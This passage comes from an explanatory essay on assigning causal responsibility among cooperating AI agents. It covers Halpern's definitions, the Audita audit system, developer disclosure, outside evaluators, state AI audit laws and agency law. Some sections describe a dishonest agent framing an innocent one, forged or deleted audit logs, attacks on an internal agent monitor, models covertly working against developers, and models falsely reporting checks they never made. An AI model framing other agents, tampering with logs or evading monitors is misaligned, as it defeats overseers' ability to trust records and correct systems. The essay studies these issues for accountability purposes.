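2. If the acts had gone differently, while certain other facts stayed as they actually were, the outcome would not have happened.
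3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The clause about other facts resolves the case of the two transfer orders. The bank did not carry out the later order. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the earlier order, no money moves, so the earlier order was a cause. Removing the later order makes no difference, whichever facts she holds fixed, so the later order was not a cause. In the case of the two approvals, neither approval meets the conditions alone but the pair does, so each is part of a cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, Halpern remarks, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing could also count as a cause.

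Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, object to clearing the pre-empted actor. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. To clear Billy, the definition imagines that Suzy does not throw and that Billy's accurate throw still misses, an outcome no agent chose. If Suzy and Billy were assassins firing at the same victim, Baier and colleagues argue, we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. They are right that both assassins are guilty, but an account-taker can record that both did something forbidden and that only one bullet killed the victim.

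The verdict also depends on which facts the investigator puts into the model. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, notes that a model without a variable for smoking cannot show that smoking caused someone's cancer. He considers this an advantage because it leads people to argue about which model describes the world better, as they should. A firm and a search company could therefore accept the same definition of causation and still disagree about who caused a loss.

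### A vote of five agents

Causation is all or nothing, so a voter in a landslide counts as a cause just as much as a voter in a close race. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) defined a degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the act. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

Suppose five agents vote on a payment that needs three approvals to go through. At 3–2, any approver could have stopped the payment by voting the other way, so k = 0 and each of the three has a degree of responsibility of 1. At 5–0, two other approvers would have to change their votes before any one approver could stop the payment, so k = 2 and each approver has degree 1/3. Halpern's 2015 version also gives 1/3 at 5–0, because the smallest set of votes whose reversal would stop the payment contains three votes,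 and each vote in it gets 1/3.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a whole into shares. If the approvals arrive one at a time in random order, an agent's share is the probability that its approval is the third, which is the decisive one. That probability is 1/5 for each of five approvers and 1/3 for each of three.

| Vote | Other votes that must change first | Degree of each approver | Shapley share of each approver |
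|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 4–1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3–2 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The degree of responsibility measures how close one act came to being decisive, and the approvers' degrees can add up to more than 1. In the 3–2 vote they add up to 3. Shapley shares always add up to the whole, which makes them convenient for dividing a bill, but they cannot be compared between cases. Each approver's share is 1/3 in the 3–2 vote and also in a 3–0 vote on a panel of three where two approvals are enough, although no single vote was decisive in the 3–0 case. The degree distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 for each approver in the first and 1/2 in the second.

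Shapley shares work better than the degree of responsibility when agents have unequal influence. Suppose four agents have three, two, two and one votes, a payment needs five votes, and all four approve it. No agent could have blocked the payment alone, but each could have done so with one other agent, so all four have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The agent with three votes could have blocked it with any of the other three, while the agent with one vote could have done so only with the agent with three. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out that the degree of responsibility ignores this difference because it depends on the size of the smallest set of changes, not on how many such sets exist. The Shapley shares are 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12.

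Neither number is the true amount of responsibility. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, prove that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing a group's blame among its members that has several desirable properties, but this is decisive only for someone who wants those properties. The degree of responsibility has some psychological support. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), it broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

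### The payment under both measures

In its simplest form, the payment case has two causes. The search agent supplied a false number (F = 1), the checking agent missed it (M = 1), and the loss required both, so L = min(F, M). Each agent therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2. Using the Shapley shares to split the loss would assign 20,000 euros to each agent.

A single-culprit method would select either the search agent or the checking agent, depending on how it defines the decisive step. Either choice leaves out an agent that would have prevented the loss by acting correctly. The degree of 1 for each agent also explains why the two companies could argue indefinitely, because each can prove that the other's agent could have prevented the loss.

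If the investigator adds the payment agent, which could have refused to send the money, that agent also has degree 1. The other two degrees do not change, but the Shapley shares fall to 1/3 each. The search company would then bear a third of the loss instead of half, although its agent did the same thing. If the investigator also listed the planning agent, which passed the number on, the search company's share would fall to a quarter. Counting companies instead of agents returns the shares to 1/2 each, so anyone who wants to divide money by Shapley shares should first decide which to count.

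The degree of responsibility has the opposite weakness. In a chain where every step was necessary, every agent has degree 1, including those that only did what they were told, so distinguishing between them requires something other than causation.

### How Audita reaches a verdict

Du and Chen published Audita in August 2026 to make that distinction. It combines a tamper-evident record with the causal definition above and a list of each agent's duties. Its authors designed it for fleets of robots under the command of language models, but the steps also fit the payment:

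1. **Signed messages.** Each message carries its author's signature, references to the earlier messages it acts on, and the effect the author intends, such as "40,000 euros leaves the firm's account". By citing a message, an agent confirms that it acted because of that message, so an investigator does not have to guess.
2. **A declared outcome.** Whoever requests the audit states the harm as a condition that a program can test, for instance that the money reached an account that is not the supplier's.
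3. **The effect test.** A program checks whether each message's intended effect happened and contributed to the outcome. It drops the duplicate order that the bank rejected, whatever the message contained.
4. **Grading.** The program looks for the smallest sets of acts that caused the outcome under Halpern's 2015 definition. It treats a required message that nobody sent as an act of omission, so the missed check can have a degree too.
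5. **Re-execution.** The system runs the incident again without each supposed cause. It reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a margin fixed in advance.
6. **The verdict.** For each agent or person, the report lists the duty, any breach of it, the degree of causation and the harm.

An agent that sent several messages receives the highest degree of responsibility of any cause it took part in. Du and Chen chose this rule so that an agent cannot change its degree by splitting its output into more messages. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which also deals with agents that act repeatedly, argues that the degree should also depend on how large a part the agent played in the cause.

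In the payment case, with the number also passing through the planning agent, the verdict might look like this:

| Agent | Duty | Breach | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent | Copy the number from the signed contract | Yes, if it used a web page | 1 |
| Planning agent | Pass the number on unchanged | No | 1 |
| Checking agent | Compare the number with the bank's register | Yes | 1 |
| Payment agent | Pay only accounts marked "verified" | No | 1 |

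The harm is 40,000 euros in every row. The agents differ in the breach column but not in their degrees. Audita would also mark the planning agent as a conduit, meaning that it faithfully relayed what it received.

### What the experiments measured

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models that solved school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers answered, an aggregator combined the answers under a declared duty, and a verifier checked the result. They planted faults in three sets of 480 cases and measured how far each method's responsibility profile was from the true one, so lower scores are better.

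The other test, CulpaBench, consists of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility with several robots. The structures of these incidents come from 42 public records of robot accidents and include redundant commands, pre-empted commands and omissions.

| Method | Error on the mathematics teams | Average error on five accident structures |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges the whole record at once | 0.589 | 0.303 |
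| Changing one act at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley shares | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita with duties and the correct answer | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita with duties but no correct answer | 0.159 | not reported |

These results favour Audita partly because of how the tests were designed. The true profile for the mathematics teams follows Chockler and Halpern's degrees, adjusted for the declared duties, and Audita calculates nearly the same thing. Shapley shares measure something different, so part of their error comes from the difference in definition. On the accident structures, a score of zero mainly confirms that the program calculates what its designers intended. The comparison also favours Audita because the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. With the smallest model tested, Shapley shares beat Audita by 0.041 to 0.111.

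The results that depend less on the scoring rule are more persuasive. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, the language-model judges blamed somebody every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer, while Audita blamed nobody. In another 74 incidents, a worker was struck during maintenance because an agent had not sent the required halt. When the prompt did not list that agent as a candidate, the judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs. An account-taker who uses a language model as a judge should therefore list everyone who had a duty to act, as well as everyone who acted.

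Joint responsibility was also far more common than Du and Chen had expected. A solver and the aggregator were both causes in 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41 harmful incidents, although the researchers had planted only one fault. (The paper gives the range as 95% to 98%, but 43 of 47 is 91%.) These results depend on the duty they gave the aggregator, because without it, failing to correct a solver would not count as a cause. But most firms that add a checking agent give it that duty, so similar systems should often fail jointly.

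### Three assumptions and what happens without them

Audita's guarantees assume that the system can be replayed exactly, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key.

Exact replay requires fixed model weights, fixed random seeds and a server that runs one replay at a time, because simultaneous requests can slightly change a model's calculations. For provider-hosted commercial models, Audita instead repeats the run many times and reports a statistical estimate. On old logs that cannot be replayed, a reduced version of Audita found the responsible agent no more often than ordinary judges did.

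The assumption about recorded messages is the hardest to meet in the payment case. The search agent may have read a page that a fraudster planted, and the fraudster signed nothing. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, 0.157 of the responsibility could not be traced. Audita did not shift it to anyone else in any of 1,200 trials, so its verdicts were incomplete but not false. When some coordination is unrecorded, clearing an agent means only that the record contains no evidence against it.

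If a thief has the search agent's key, every signature is valid and Audita assigns responsibility to the wrong party. Audita can handle forged and deleted entries. Forged entries fail verification and change nothing, whereas in an unsigned copy of the same record they caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 trials. After a deletion, Audita reports a range. If someone deletes one of two redundant approvals, the remaining approver's degree of responsibility becomes "between 1/2 and 1", because the surviving evidence no longer rules out that it was the only cause.

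Calculation time is another limit, because it roughly doubles with each additional act under suspicion, from about one second for eight acts to 62 seconds for 14. At that rate, 20 acts would take more than an hour, and a long run may have hundreds. All the tests were simulations, without real robots or commercial systems.

### Why involvement is not culpability

A dishonest agent can make an innocent agent a cause of harm. Suppose a payment agent diverts money only when a request comes from a particular planning agent. The money would have been safe without that request, so the planning agent has degree 1. Every signature is genuine, and a replay confirms the result. Du and Chen staged such attacks in 600 incidents and raised the innocent agent's degree to 1 in all of them. Audita requires a breach in the accused agent's own signed conduct, so it never found the innocent agent culpable. It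 also identified the attacker every time.

The protection depends on how well the duties are written. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding on culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases, so whoever writes the duties largely decides who is culpable. A firm could give its search supplier a duty that no supplier can always fulfil, such as "never return a false number".

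Du and Chen also prove that wherever an agent can follow every duty and still be wrong, no standard based on the record alone can both clear all dutiful agents and catch every wrong output that caused harm. For example, a search agent might have copied the number from a signed contract that contained a misprint. Such a standard could rightly clear the agent, but the firm would still have lost the money.

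Chockler and Halpern also account for what agents know by defining a degree of blame, the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. The calculation can also use what someone should have known instead of what they knew. A doctor who is unaware of a drug's well-documented side effects has no blame given his actual beliefs, but a lot given the beliefs he should have had.

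The degree of blame can be misleading when harms are rare. If 2% of account numbers are false, an operator who turns off the check before a payment has a degree of blame of only 0.02, because in 98% of cases the check would have found nothing. But the firm installed the check to catch the other 2%, so a low degree of blame doesn't excuse a breach. Chockler and Halpern caution that their measures leave out intentions and alternative actions, which a moral judgment must also consider.

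### Cases that remain open

Collusion without agreement is hard to handle with any of these methods. Agents in simulated markets have divided products between them without exchanging a message. Each agent's restraint can be a cause of the higher prices, since prices would have fallen if it had expanded. But each agent may only have responded profitably to what it saw, and there are no messages that cite one another. There is also no single moment at which a gradual harm occurs, and Du and Chen exclude such harms from Audita. A regulator could instead give each firm a duty about its own output, so that a breach could be proved without proving an agreement. Like any fixed threshold, this would risk false alarms.

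The stock agents caused harm without breaking a rule. Audita would report that each order was a cause and that nobody was culpable. That is accurate about the agents, but the firm has still paid for a useless batch. More usefully, Baier and colleagues distinguish causing an outcome from having had the power to prevent it, given what one knew. Each stock agent caused the surplus, but only the two together had the power to ensure exactly one order. The next question is who prevented them from acting together, and here it was whoever deployed them without a shared list of orders. Du and Chen cite related work by Jiang and Naumov on who could have prevented a gap in responsibility.

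There may be no such person when the agents belong to different companies. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak in which every model stays within its own access limits, but their combined outputs reveal protected information. For example, one company's agent might publish salaries by job title while another's publishes employees' job titles by name. Neither company could see the combination in its own tests. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

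Assigning each agent a separate degree of responsibility is misleading when the agents share an underlying model. Suppose the five agents that approved the payment 5–0 all run on the same model and made the same mistake. Each has degree 1/3, which suggests responsibility was widely spread. But if a flaw in the model produced all five votes, correcting that flaw would have stopped the payment, so the flaw has degree 1. The investigator will find the flaw only if the causal model has a variable for it, as with smoking and cancer.

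Such a vote also protects less than it seems to when the agents tend to make the same mistakes. If each of five agents wrongly approved 10% of false payments independently, a majority would approve a false payment less than 1% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, a majority would approve 10%, the same as one agent alone. Bisconti and colleagues warn that supervising models can inherit the biases of the models they supervise, and they recommend varied sources of oversight. An account-taker can therefore question a deployer's decision to use five copies of one model, whatever responsibility the model's developer has.

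An agent's name, model or memory can also change between the harm and the inquiry. This does not alter what caused the loss, because the degree of responsibility belongs to an act at a particular time. But replaying the act as proof requires the old version, and retraining the new agent may correct nothing. The finding should therefore name the version that acted and the company that ran it, so that the company keeps its obligations when its agents change.

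### Whether a group can be responsible

Researchers disagree about whether responsibility ultimately belongs to individuals or to the system. Baier and colleagues place it with individuals. They hold a person responsible only if that person can plan and act intentionally, contributed causally to the outcome, and could have acted otherwise. They analyse groups only to calculate a degree of responsibility for each member. Their model assumes agency without testing for it, so it can't show that a software agent qualifies.

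Hu and colleagues instead argue that a system of language-model agents should be treated as a unified whole, and that responsible behaviour means agreement across that whole throughout its life. The stock-agent case supports this view, because inspecting either agent alone would reveal no fault. But Thompson's objection to blaming organisations also applies to systems of agents. If only the system is responsible, its members are all guilty or all excused. The missed check in the payment case was one agent's failure, and blaming the whole system would hide that.

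Friedenberg and Halpern take a position between these two. They say a group can be blameworthy when its members could have changed the outcome by coordinating, even if no member could have alone, and they then divide that blame among the members. This handles the 5–0 vote well, since any three approvers could have stopped the payment. It works less well for agents that had no way to coordinate, because the group could then have changed the outcome only in theory.

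Whichever view is right, a person or company still has to provide the remedy when a group is found responsible. Cranefield and Oren treat assigning blame as only one stage of accountability, which comes after giving accounts and before changing conduct. For the stock agents, changing conduct matters more than assigning blame. The firm can give both agents a shared list of orders without first deciding how much of the surplus each caused.

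## Disclosure by developers and outside audits

When five approving agents run on one model, the firm that deployed them relies on the model's developer for most of what it knows about the model's flaws. Developers publish several kinds of document that might help. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its abilities and safety test results. In a risk report, the developer uses such results and a description of its safeguards to argue how dangerous its models are. An incident report explains something that went wrong.

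### What stays with the developer

Developers can be candid in these documents. OpenAI, for example, disclosed in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. But the developer decides what to test and which results to publish. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes an admission by Anthropic's chief executive about his company's reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

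Developers have good reasons for some omissions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic withholds information that could help attackers, as well as commercially sensitive details about computing power and training. Other gaps arise because a system card describes the model as the developer tested it, while each deployer adds its own prompt, tools and memory. Someone investigating the payment case might learn from the card how often the model claims to have done work it has not done, but could not learn from it whether the firm had told its checking agent to consult the bank's register.

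Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers to report some incidents. According to Carahsoft, a technology supplier, a developer must tell the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours of learning of a critical safety incident, and must alert the police or another public safety authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials may therefore learn of incidents that the public never hears about.

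### What the two indexes measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major developers out of 100 by checking what they publish against a list of things they could disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The 2025 edition added questions and companies, so the fall does not prove that any particular company became more secretive. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM and Writer, were the most open. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. The researchers think this suggests that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one.

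A high score shows that a company has published a lot, not that its models are safe, since a developer could earn points by fully describing weak safeguards. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked closely with the researchers also scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into the scoring process.

For agents, the nearest equivalent is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used products instead of ranking companies. Its six categories are legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. These are closer to what a firm choosing a search agent needs to know, because they concern the whole product as well as the model inside it. The index appeared in February 2026, so it does not cover agents built on models released since then, and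 it cannot cover agents that firms build for themselves.

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found in the first edition of *The AI Agent Index* that developers said plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety and risk management. The index was based on public information and correspondence with developers, so a blank safety entry could mean that the developer had run no test or that it had run one and did not disclose the result. Only someone with access to the developer's records can tell which.

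### Auditing a company, a model or an application

In a 2023 paper on auditing large language models, Mökander and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit. A governance audit examines the company that provides the model, including its procedures and decision-making. A model audit tests the model before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model.

The firm in the payment case would learn something different from each audit. A governance audit might establish that the developer runs the safety tests it promises. A model audit might show how often the model reports checks it never made. Only an application audit would be likely to reveal that the checking agent does not contact the bank's register, and the firm would have to commission it, because the developer does not control that agent. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to coordinate the levels so that the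 results of one inform the others. In this case, if the model audit found a high rate of false reports, the application auditor would know to test whether reported checks were actually made.

### One audit from claim to published finding

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section covered automated research and development, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. METR assessed the reasoning in Anthropic's own case, which relied partly on a survey about the use of its models.

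In its 8 May review, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In METR's view, the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the granularity and framing of its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR added that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

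METR found that Anthropic's report gave readers too little reason to accept its conclusion, but it did not find that the risk was high. Even so, an outsider told the public that a developer's safety case was inadequate, which readers would not have learned from any system card.

A developer can limit a review like this from the start, because the reviewer assesses the claims the developer has chosen to make, using evidence the developer supplies. According to METR, Anthropic's evidence for a pilot review in 2025 included test results, observations of models in use and information about safeguards. If a developer left out a test with awkward results, a reviewer who depended on such evidence might never know the test existed.

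A company's last opportunity to limit what an outside audit reveals comes at publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, and wrote the public report only after the companies had approved which of their non-public information it could disclose. A company can therefore keep readers from seeing the facts behind a conclusion, even if it cannot change the conclusion.

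### Evaluators inside the laboratories

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes early trial evaluations for Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and says that METR did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to do the same, with "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow a model's training and question staff, instead of testing only the finished product.

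The companies and evaluators then had to agree on who would control the published findings. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control, according to two people Reuters interviewed for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was seeking only the right to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

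Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted text. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in another risk report, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

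OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
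| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by reward | The assessment covers one run, not the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

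ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says it gives the assessors some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz regards the four as credible but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise, because the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat and may speak only to certain staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same criticism, though its parent company is suing OpenAI. The criticism is fair if "employee-like access" means what it appears to mean, since an employee can follow up a chance remark without first negotiating what they may examine. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments is a governance audit, which would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

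If OpenAI declines to attest to something an employee said, Apollo's terms allow it to report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know there was a gap.

### The White House accord and the state laws

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test. OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of fulfilling the accord, so one short engagement can apparently count towards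 it.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September and whose enacted text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives the state a role in deciding who is competent to audit. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". It must also have procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of conflicts of interest and false statements in audit reports. The law explicitly does not require anyone to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm, a court may consider an audit carried out to the law's standards but need not accept its result.

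The governor signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. With only a registry, the client still chooses and normally pays the auditor, and the state has no control over the findings.

Illinois goes further and requires audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the duty applies to frontier-model developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but may impose security and confidentiality protocols. It must publish a summary and a redacted report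 within 30 days, according to Carahsoft. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can limit or overrule the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture; it has discussed pilots that non-profits would fund themselves | Anthropic can redact METR's reports narrowly and must approve SecureBio's |
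| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI agrees the scope and access, and can ask for redactions |
| White House accord | Each company | Left open | The company, since nobody can enforce the accord |
| California's SB 813 | Whoever commissions the audit | The assessed party may pay | The agency can end a designation; a court can disagree with an audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The developer, which retains the auditor | The developer can set confidentiality rules; the attorney general decides whether to seek penalties |

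These arrangements may change before the first compulsory audit. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. In an earlier essay he called for mandatory third-party testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such an agency would add a new power, since none of the five arrangements lets an auditor or an official stop a release because of what an audit finds.

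### Independence, secrecy and formal compliance

According to Infobae, Anthropic says that evaluators of advanced models need expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to meeting the conditions on access and publication. Its arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is harder to reconcile with the condition on independence. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

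Payment alone does not disqualify an auditor, because companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. SB 813 allows payment at market rates but forbids any fee that depends on the result, which removes the most direct pressure on the auditor. However, an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, and Illinois requires a new audit every year. Carahsoft reports that the Illinois auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, but if that rule covers only investments, this incentive will remain. A state could address it by assigning auditors from its own list and paying them through a levy on developers.

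Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison supports giving outside auditors continuous access, but it leaves out that bank examiners work for the regulators. A bank cannot choose its examiners or negotiate what they may publish, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could decline to renew the arrangement.

The companies' strongest argument for keeping some control is that a laboratory's secrets are valuable and evaluators may later work with its rivals. Reuters reports that negotiators discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The bar seems reasonable, but having employees observe would make it much harder for staff to speak freely. Evaluators need staff to do so because employees know which tests the company didn't run.

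Staff may already be wary of speaking to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC story. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says his former colleagues are afraid to speak. If so, an evaluator who relies on interviews would learn less from them.

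Compulsory audits carry a different risk, that a company will satisfy the auditor without becoming safer. Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a move from describing safety processes to showing that they work as intended, which is an improvement on self-reporting. But Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the law follows California's SB 53 in significant part, and SB 53 has each large developer write its own safety framework. If the Illinois auditor also checks compliance with a document the developer wrote, a developer with a vague framework will pass more easily than one with a demanding framework. For example, if a developer promises "appropriate testing" before release, the auditor can confirm that testing took place but has little basis for saying that the tests were too weak to find anything.

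Transluce's work at OpenAI addresses this problem by examining whether the tests themselves are good enough. A useful law would require annual audits, as Illinois does, and leave the auditor free to criticise the standard as well as the company's compliance with it. Developers could object that few auditors are qualified to do so. But MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that Illinois's delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise. It also notes that the Illinois, California and New York laws cover only the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. These laws would therefore not require an audit of an agent that might send 40,000 euros to the wrong account.

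### Why a model audit says little about many agents

A model audit measures how a model responds to inputs the auditor chooses. In a multi-agent system, many of the model's inputs come from other agents. Suppose an auditor finds that a model catches 95% of false account numbers when asked to compare them with a register. In the firm's system, the planning agent might tell the checking agent that someone has already verified the number. The checking agent would then never make the comparison, so the 95% figure, though accurate, would be irrelevant to the loss.

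Auditing every model in the system would not solve the problem. The search agent may pass an audit that tests whether it faithfully reports what it finds on the web, and the checking agent may pass one that tests whether it follows instructions. Neither audit would establish who is responsible for noticing when a web page is false. The agents may also belong to different companies, each with its own auditor and confidentiality rules. None of the arrangements above gives one auditor access to both sides of a transaction between companies.

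Even with access, auditors lack good methods. Mother Jones reports that after the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, Ryan Greenblatt acknowledged that there were no good approaches for overseeing many AI systems working together. The investigators had six days on site and more agent-written material than people could read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

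Auditors do better when they test the system around a model. According to METR, one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A firm could run a much smaller exercise of the same kind. In a test environment, it could replace the search agent's reply with a false account number, let its other agents run as usual, and see whether anything stops the payment. The firm would not need the search company's permission or access to the model's developer, and it could repeat the test whenever either company changed an agent.

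## Legal responsibility for what agents do

Suppose the firm never ran such a test and the 40,000 euros are gone. Because the firm paid a stranger, in most legal systems it still owes the supplier the money, unless the supplier helped to cause the mistake, for instance by letting criminals take over its email account. To claim the money, the supplier has to prove the contract and the missing payment, but nobody has to establish which agent failed.

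The firm therefore pays twice. It could sue the company that operates the search agent, the developer that built the firm's payment software, or the developer of the underlying model. To win against any of them, it has to prove more than the supplier did.

### Whether an agent can bind the firm

Agency law governs when one person's acts bind another. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the definition of agency in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law. The definition requires both the principal and the agent to consent to the agent acting for the principal. Software cannot consent, so the payment agent is not an agent in this legal sense. That does little to protect the firm, however, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects courts to treat such a system as the deployer's instrument and hold the deployer responsible for what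 it does.

The harder disputes are about how far the agent's authority went. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to arrange access but not to commit him to a large payment. If a human assistant had done this, the organisers could have argued apparent authority, meaning that the man's own conduct reasonably led them to think the assistant could make the deal. It is unclear whether a broad instruction and an email account are enough to create apparent authority when the assistant is software.

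The firm has no such argument against its bank, because the manager signed a delegation for one payment of up to 40,000 euros and the agent stayed within it.

### The company behind the search agent

The firm's best claim is for breach of contract. If the search company promised to copy account numbers from signed contracts, the firm only has to prove the promise, the breach and the loss. The claim is likely to fail if the terms offer information without any guarantee, or cap damages at a month's fees.

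Without a useful contract, the firm would have to prove negligence. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, negligence in English law requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and resulting harm and loss. The duty is a problem because the firm lost only money, and common-law courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss. They make an exception when someone carelessly gives information knowing that another person will rely on it. Yao applies this doctrine, negligent misrepresentation, to cases where a person acts on information from an AI system. The firm would have a fair chance if the search company knew that its customers used the numbers to make payments.

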